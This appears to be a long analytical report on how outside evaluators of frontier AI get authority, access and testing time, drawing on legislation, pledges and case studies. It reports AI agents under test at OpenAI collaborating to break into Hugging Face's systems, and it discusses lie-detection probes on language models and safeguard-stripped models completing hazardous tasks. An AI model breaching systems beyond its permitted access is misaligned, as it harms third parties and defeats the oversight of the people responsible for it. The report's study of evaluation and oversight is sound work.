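An evaluator's private questions are useful only while the developer hasn't trained a model on them. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said the company trained the model on only the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of puzzles. Anthropic had also trained it on the public test portion. The company could still report a meaningful score because the organisers kept a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

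A developer can also gain an advantage from knowing the test method, even without knowing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform on the road. An AI developer wouldn't need anything so elaborate, because it usually knows when a test is taking place, and it controls the model throughout.

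Developers, however, have legitimate reasons to watch evaluators, since they want to know that evaluators are staying within agreed limits and guarding their secrets. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs information that the other wants to hide. The usual arrangement favours the developer, because evaluators generally reach the model through an interface on the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers offer certain customers a service that retains no data, but it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that it works.

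Secrecy also has drawbacks for the evaluator. After METR, then known as ARC, audited one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. OpenAI's setup guide suggests a partial solution, since a developer can explain how to get the most from its model without seeing the evaluator's questions.

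Bucknall and colleagues also consider using a neutral intermediary who could see both sides' information, or using secure areas on computer chips that could keep each side's secrets from the other. An early demonstration of such hardware could run only simple benchmark tests and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers and evaluators use.

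Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluators have "minimal bargaining power" over access and privacy while their agreements with developers remain voluntary. They add that a badly drafted legal requirement for outside evaluation could reverse the imbalance and endanger the security of the models.

Unless its private tests are better protected, an evaluator uses them up as it works. If it has 200 questions and tests each of a developer's models on 50 new ones, the developer could have recorded all of them after four evaluations. The evaluator then has to write more questions or accept that its next result may partly measure what the model has already seen.

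## Who gives an evaluator authority

An evaluator's private test questions lose value with use, but the rights it has been granted can last. A developer can grant rights in a contract, and a government can grant them by licensing evaluators or by requiring developers to engage one. These rights are worth little unless they can change a decision that would otherwise have favored the developer.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

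In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Some projects are disastrous, so a boss who has learned nothing would rather accept an informed subordinate's proposal than pick at random. She keeps the right to overrule him but has no reason to use it.

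A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release can be in the boss's position. Suppose the developer finds out for itself how dangerous the model is with probability 0.3, and the evaluator independently finds out with probability 0.8.

| Who finds out | Probability | Whose view prevails if the developer has the right to decide | Whose view prevails if the evaluator has it |
|---|---|---|---|
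| Both | 0.24 | Developer's | Evaluator's |
| Only the developer | 0.06 | Developer's | Developer's |
| Only the evaluator | 0.56 | Evaluator's | Evaluator's |
| Neither | 0.14 | Nobody's | Nobody's |

Even with no right to stop anything, the evaluator determines the outcome with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A right to decide would raise this to 0.80. The extra 0.24 comes entirely from cases in which both sides know the facts, so the right changes the outcome only when they also want different things. If they would agree in 20 of these 24 cases per 100, a veto for the evaluator would change the other four decisions.

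All this assumes that the developer will follow advice it can't check, which depends on how close the two sides' aims are. Let a be the probability that the evaluator recommends what the developer would have chosen if it had known the facts. Suppose that following such a recommendation is worth 10 to the developer, following any other is worth −5, and ignoring the evaluator is worth 0. The developer then expects to gain 10a − 5(1 − a) by following the advice, which is positive only if a is more than one-third. The expected gain is 8.5 when a is 0.9 and 2.5 when a is 0.5, but when a is 0.3 the developer expects to lose 0.5 and ignores the evaluator. The evaluator's real authority therefore stays at 0.56 as long as a is above one-third and is zero below that, so a formal right is most valuable to an evaluator whose aims the developer distrusts.

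Milder distrust can also reduce the evaluator's real authority, because it gives the developer a reason to investigate more. If the developer raises its chance of finding out from 0.3 to 0.6, the evaluator's advice decides the outcome with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate who expects to be overruled more often makes less effort. If the evaluator also makes less effort and its chance of finding out falls to 0.5, the probability drops to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

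The model is too favorable to evaluators in assuming that they are more likely than developers to learn the relevant facts, since developers usually know more about their own AI systems. Aghion and Tirole also list urgency among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority, because a hurried boss has less time to look into the matter. Before a launch, however, the evaluator is usually in just as much of a hurry as the developer.

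The last row of the table deserves more attention than its 0.14 suggests. When nobody knows, as with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in the US Congress, would place that burden on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that the system would rely on independent verification organisations.

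### Why capable evaluators are hard to control

A government that wants to rely on evaluators faces a trade-off between their competence and its control over them, which Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl (2020) analyse in *Competence versus control*. They call the party that delegates the governor and the party that does the work the intermediary. Governors use intermediaries for competences they lack, such as expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the capacity to operate on the ground. The more a governor needs these competences, the more power the intermediary has over it, and the harder the intermediary is to discipline. Tighter control reduces the intermediary's competence, because an intermediary that has to follow detailed instructions can't develop or use the judgement that made it worth engaging.

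In ordinary agency theory, more monitoring costs money but brings the agent's behavior closer to what the principal wants. With AI evaluators, more monitoring can also make the agent worse at the job. A regulator that approves every test in advance will know exactly what the evaluator is doing, but the tests may be out of date by the time the evaluator runs them on new models.

The Trump administration has faced this problem. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, officials had been suspicious of the groups best suited to reviewing models because of their perceived ideological leanings. Many reviewers had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The officials therefore had too few competent evaluators whose aims they trusted. They could have chosen less expert evaluators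 with more congenial views and risked missing dangers, or accepted the experts and worried about their motives.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would license verification organisations, contains the same tension in its rules on revoking a licence. Applicants must submit a plan that sets out their tests and methods. A licensed organisation can lose its licence if it departs from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The bill eases this conflict by requiring each plan to explain how the methods will keep up with new technology.

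A licence is also a weak means of control when few organisations hold one. If five verifiers share the work equally and the regulator revokes one licence, the other four must each take on 25% more work to serve the developers affected. A regulator might hesitate to revoke a licence over a careless report in that case. With 20 verifiers, the extra work would be about 5% each, so the threat would be more credible. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry, so officials would at least know if there were too few.

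### Contracts and pledges

Evaluators today usually get their rights from a contract, which contains only what the developer has agreed to. A contract can still give the evaluator real authority, for example by scheduling the tests before the release decision, but it ends when the engagement does.

A public pledge lets people outside a company see what it has promised. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of directors. The committee receives the auditors' reports and makes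 sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. The accord also gives auditors a narrow task. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore pass if those controls worked as designed.

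Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in early December the companies each set a deadline of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

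The deadline could briefly help evaluators. NPR quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, as saying that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and six companies needed an auditor within four weeks. However, any independent "auditor or evaluator" meets the requirement, so a company unhappy with one organisation's terms could sign with another or use an evaluator it already had.

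The directors' committee may matter more than the deadline. Outside directors have the formal authority to overrule executives but little time to study a model. If they had a 0.1 chance of finding out for themselves how dangerous a model was, and an auditor had a 0.8 chance, the auditor would decide with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.56 in the earlier example, where the advice goes to the better-informed developer. But the directors also hear from executives, who know more than they do, see them far more often, and may disagree with the auditor. Under the accord, the directors receive reports from both the internal and the external auditors, and they would have to decide whom to believe.

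NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test the models that pose the gravest risks, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be at least as dangerous yet still acceptably safe, or if the developer searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator.

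Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator. The developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes any available reports from external evaluators, or justifies not having used one. A bad finding has no automatic effect, but it reaches an authority that can act on it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts of its own choosing to evaluate a model on its behalf. Developers don't have to sign the code, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not, but those that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

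### Licences and statutes

A statute can give an evaluator rights the developer never agreed to. NPR quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, as saying companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He thinks this will change only when the law requires third-party evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American attempt. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In a paper on the preceding draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued for private verifiers because they are more agile than a federal regulator. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November,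 with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that the revised bill still relied on verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte was not formally attached to it. The provisions below come from the July text, so some may have changed.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier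 sends its full findings to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time.

The developer selects the evaluator in both cases. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to this arrangement and proposes that insurers assess the risk, with their own money at stake.

A finding that the developer broke its own framework could support legal action, because the bill requires the developer to follow its framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per day of violation. If the verifier instead finds the framework inadequate, it recommends corrective action. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send this opinion to the Commerce Department. It faces fines for missing these steps or misrepresenting what it has done, but the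 bill sets no fine for only declining the advice.

Stronger action is possible only when a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The verifier has no veto, but a Secretary with few experts of his own might depend heavily on its judgement. He must still give written reasons and the factual basis for his finding, so he can't simply sign what the verifier sends him. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, asked for more ways to make companies close gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent. Without them, a serious but slower danger leads only to a recommendation and an unfavourable opinion.

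The bill does more to change the verifier's incentives. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier may still lose a client by reporting honestly, but doing so also protects the licence it needs to work for the largest developers. However, a cautious verifier may recommend remedies for every conceivable weakness, leaving the Secretary and the public unable to tell which warnings matter.

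The same bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Reynolds and Francis attributed accounting firms' strictness with important clients partly to the damage a lawsuit could do. Verifiers would face little of that pressure, so the regulator's willingness to revoke licences would matter more.

Even if Congress passed the July text tomorrow, verifiers could wait about 18 months for these rights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after it licensed the first verifier with room for a client. This estimate assumes that the department would meet its deadline and issue a licence at once.

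Connecticut and California have tried offering developers legal protection for voluntarily submitting to outside verification. AI Frontiers reports that an AI law Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have offered stronger protection by shielding developers from liability for harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. SB 53, a frontier safety law California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they have used third-party evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

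A benefit of this kind gives an evaluator leverage in proportion to what the certificate is worth to the developer. If a developer expects certification to save it $20 million in legal costs, it would accept up to that much in fees, delay and repairs, but it would forgo the certificate if the evaluator demanded changes costing $30 million. Developers that expect few lawsuits, or whose models are risky enough to need expensive repairs, have the least reason to take part.

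| Source of authority | Who selects the evaluator | Who receives the report | Legal effect of a bad finding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer; others if the contract allows | None, unless the contract provides for one | Usual practice |
| White House accord | Developer | Committee of the developer's board | None | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
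| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer, which passes available reports to the AI Office | None by itself; the Commission can act under the AI Act | Applies to developers that signed |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy | Can support fines for breaking its own framework | July bill pending; revised version released |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer and Commerce Department together | Recommendations; referral for an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | As above |
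| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved organisations | Developer can use the certificate in court | Loses the help of a certificate | Enacted |
| California's SB 813 | Typically the developer, from accredited bodies | Developer could have used the certificate in court | Would have lost the liability shield | Failed |

In every row, the developer makes the choice. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would avoid this by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. Hashim and colleagues say the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model under the draft. The government would have the expertise and the right to decide, but it would first have to recruit the experts.

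### A mandate in practice

New York City has tried requiring outside audits of automated systems. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank people for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

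The audit mostly consists of calculating ratios. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American discrimination lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio, but doesn't require it to stop using the tool if the ratio is low. A low ratio could still help a rejected candidate sue under other laws, which gives an employer a reason not to publish it.

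For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates for 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may believe its software falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, as one would expect if employers with worse figures did not publish theirs.

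Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. It didn't clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out the definitions among themselves. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Although the law required audits, auditors still had to negotiate over scope and access, much as AI evaluators do without such a requirement.

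Official enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

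An employer might take the risk because an audit can cost more than the fines it expects to pay. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A year of use without an audit could therefore bring fines of about $180,000 or more. If an audit costs $20,000, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of paying a full year's fines is below about 11%. With two complaints in two years, few employers can have thought the chance was that high. The mandate apparently failed to make skipping an audit unattractive to many employers.

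A mandate should be easier to enforce for frontier AI than for hiring software. New York has a vast number of employers, and an outsider can't see which of them use a scoring tool, but only a few well-known companies build the most capable AI models. The FRONTIER Act would define these developers by revenue, spending and computing power, and have officials publish a list of those that had registered. A developer on the list could hardly claim that the law didn't apply to it. It would also have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. For a company just above the $5 billion revenue threshold, a year of maximum fines would be about 22% of its average annual revenue.

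Those provisions would address the gaps that let employers avoid an audit or withhold data from the auditor. They would do less about what happens after an audit. New York's employers could publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, and a developer under the July bill could respond to an unfavourable opinion by explaining why it disagreed. The verifier could get more than an explanation only if it had evidence that the developer had broken its own framework or that a catastrophe was imminent.

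## Access, time and contact with staff

An evaluator needs evidence to show that a developer has broken its own safety framework or that a catastrophe is near. The evidence it can get depends on how much access to the model the developer gives it, how long that access lasts, and whether the developer's staff will explain what the evaluator sees.

### What each level of access can establish

An evaluator with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers all of the model's internals, so the evaluator can trace the calculations behind an answer or retrain the model to draw out abilities that prompting misses.

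*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a second factor, how much the developer tells the evaluator about the model's training, safeguards and internal test results. It combines the two factors into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What the evaluator can do | Where it might suit |
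|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Find weaknesses and give basic assurance | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Aim its tests better and draw out more of the model's abilities | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Probably make the most accurate assessment of risk | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

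An evaluator with no early access has to test the commercial product after its release. The product's guardrails may hide what the underlying model can do.

Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice, which doesn't specify concretely what any of them requires. A developer that signed the code could therefore argue, at least for some models, that the lowest level is enough. An evaluator that wanted more would have to negotiate for it.

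The labels are coarse. Charnock and colleagues classify access as black-box even when the model's refusals are removed or its reasoning is visible, because the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. By that definition, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. But removing safeguards can change the result. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version without safeguards completed one hazardous task on most attempts, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused it outright.

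Definitions of white-box access also vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes training data and development records in the term, while Charnock and colleagues treat these separately as information. An evaluator whose contract promises "white-box access" might get the model without the records, so it is better off listing what it needs.

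### Can an evaluator trade access for something else?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor that can't get one resource can compensate with more of another. They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes. They varied how deep into the audited model a probe had access, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

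The probe's first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect when a developer passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The third was to determine whether a language model's reply was a lie. The last two tasks are scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more queries or a larger probe | Effect of seeing further inside the model |
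|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | None if the probe sees only the answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Thirty times more transcripts add 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | First internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |

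A lie-detection probe with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. A probe with both scored 0.98.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could use such exchange rates when they negotiate. An evaluator checking for the first kind of gap would waste its bargaining power by insisting on access to the model's internals, because extra queries would help it more and reveal fewer of the developer's secrets. An evaluator looking for lies has good reason to insist on access to one layer, but little reason to press for the other layers.

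On the second task, a probe given only the model's answers did no better than guessing, however many it was given. This is also the task where the evaluator has most reason to doubt the developer. An evaluator that works through an interface on the developer's servers has to trust that the replies come from the model it asked for, and on this evidence more queries wouldn't change that.

The exact numbers are a poor basis for contract terms because two of the three tasks used tiny models built for the experiment. The probes also learned from examples already labelled as honest or not, which real evaluators rarely have.

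The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others. For some kinds, extra access or data lowered the score. The experiment left out time, internal documents and conversations with staff, which matter a great deal in the engagements evaluators have described.

### The AEF-1 standard and four days with Astra

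The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to set a floor. Its AEF-1 standard lists "minimum operating conditions" for an independent evaluation. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises them, the evaluator needs:

- freedom to put its own queries to the model, and ideally access to the internals
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
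- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

Evaluators that adopt AEF-1 also answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters or safety training. It then publishes which versions it had and how long it had them.

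SecureBio's disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model shows how little testing time an evaluator can get. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before release, while under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received only four business days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, calls the model the most capable the company had broadly deployed and the first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, though SecureBio was testing biology.

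Losing a day matters more in a short evaluation than in a long one. Evaluators use extra time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun tests, as METR did when OpenAI warned it of a bug during the Codex-Max work. A four-day evaluation leaves almost no time for this. If the developer delivers the model late and keeps its launch date, the whole delay comes out of the evaluator's testing time. A contract could protect the evaluator by counting the days from delivery of a working model, but the developer would have to accept that its launch might be delayed.

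Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluations are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power", leaving evaluators to decide what terms they can accept with dignity. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects this to get worse.

OpenAI had nearly all the bargaining power over the time allowed for testing. SecureBio couldn't extend the testing window, and its only visible response to a short one was to test less. SecureBio kept control of its methods and could tell the public what had happened. Both have some value, although OpenAI may have been happy to grant them.

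*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the models, computing power and money the evaluation depends on. In the 12 African evaluation projects it examines, evaluators who had authority over only the design never achieved more than partial independence. SecureBio has far more resources than most of those projects, but it is in a similar position when it tests an unreleased model, because it can choose any test but can run it only while OpenAI keeps the model available.

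SecureBio had more time with the next major version than with GPT-5.5, which it had from 2 to 9 April. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Those three working weeks were still short of 20 business days, and the updated launch candidates arrived only on 6 November.

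The longer window gave SecureBio time for a second round of testing. In the first, it found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. It told OpenAI, received an updated version and confirmed that the update refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a tester with access only to those versions would have missed the weakness.

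The earlier disclosure could explain the extra time, but so could the White House accord OpenAI signed in between, the heavy public pressure it faced after the summer's incidents, or an easier launch schedule.

### Why developers hold back

Security is the first concern developers cite about outside access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list seven risks. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose secrets by accident, have its login details stolen, or keep access after the engagement ends. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator with several clients could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even the word probabilities available in grey-box access can help an outsider work out a model's size and design.

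Evaluations also take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up secure access, monitor it and answer questions. The people who know how to do this are busy, especially before a launch, and a long evaluation can delay the release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes its member companies using outside assessors "where appropriate", which leaves them plenty of room to weigh all these considerations.

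These reasons are genuine, but each supports a different limit. Security is a strong reason to withhold the model's internals, but it does little to justify giving a tester who can only send prompts four days instead of 20. The release schedule explains a short testing period, but the developer sets that schedule and could give evaluators access earlier or launch later.

Some of the difficulties of granting access also have known remedies. Charnock and colleagues point to practices in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, supervised rooms for reading documents and a single liaison who handles the auditor's requests. An evaluator can therefore test a developer's claim that security prevents access by offering to work on the developer's premises under its security rules. If the developer still refuses, security was probably not the main obstacle.

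### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, then investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had little legal obligation to let them in. Goyal and colleagues note that it did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules, which cover only a narrow class of critical incidents.

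METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published that week. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to what happened. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

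The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The agreement therefore excluded much of what an outsider would want to know about the company, as opposed to the agents.

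The original plan was for two days on site. It became six.

| Visit | Why it took place | Agent records available | Limit on AI use for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | Original agreement | About 285 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5–6 August | METR's first report had raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together | The same 285 or so | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | METR's second report had noted that the data were incomplete | About 1,300 in total | 400 million |

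The investigators learned on the second visit that OpenAI had assembled the first set of records by searching for signs of the intrusion. Records chosen that way could easily misrepresent how typical the behaviour was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, which the investigators checked and judged to cover the vast majority of the relevant activity. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public would have read conclusions based on less than a quarter of the records.

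The investigators still could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report.

METR couldn't compel OpenAI to provide anything, but it had some leverage because it was going to publish a report under its own name, and its drafts described the gaps in the evidence. If METR had reported that OpenAI supplied a partial selection, few readers would have been reassured, and OpenAI could improve the report only by supplying more evidence. Goodwill may explain the result equally well, as METR praises OpenAI's openness and the staff who made time during a busy period.

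The case is consistent with both the agency account and the dependence account, since a developer that merely wanted a convincing report would have made the same concessions. METR got more days, more records and ten times the capacity to analyse them, but only for the same seven questions. An evaluator may therefore find it much easier to get more evidence on an agreed subject than to get a new subject added, which is a reason to bargain hardest over scope at the start.

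OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI made Korbak the technical contact for the investigation.

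### The dismissals of October 2026

In October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company suspected the three of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. About a week before the dismissals, OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal.

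OpenAI says that the three employees violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

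The researchers dispute this and say the company never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared its intellectual property and had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators named to him as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to the press. Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR.

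Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for her work, had asked the company to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't settle who is right. A company is entitled to punish leaks, and an employee's sincere concern about safety doesn't make a leak acceptable. But the effect on evaluators depends on what the remaining staff believe. If they think their colleagues broke a clear rule, they can follow it and keep talking, but if they can't tell what was forbidden, they are safest saying as little as possible. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody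 has published a measure of how widespread the fear is.

Evaluators need conversations with staff because they can't request a document they don't know exists. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had built the datasets, which allowed METR to judge what the data left out.

Staff can also argue for an evaluator in meetings it doesn't attend, as Korbak did over METR's access. In Emerson's terms, a sympathetic employee may persuade the developer that it has a larger stake in the evaluator's work, but doesn't reduce the evaluator's dependence on the developer. Influence that relies on such employees is fragile, because the developer can reassign or dismiss them.

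OpenAI has maintained its relationship with METR, although Balesni feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end it. On 16 November, thezvi reports, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Depending on the task, their access can include source code and discussions with the responsible staff. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

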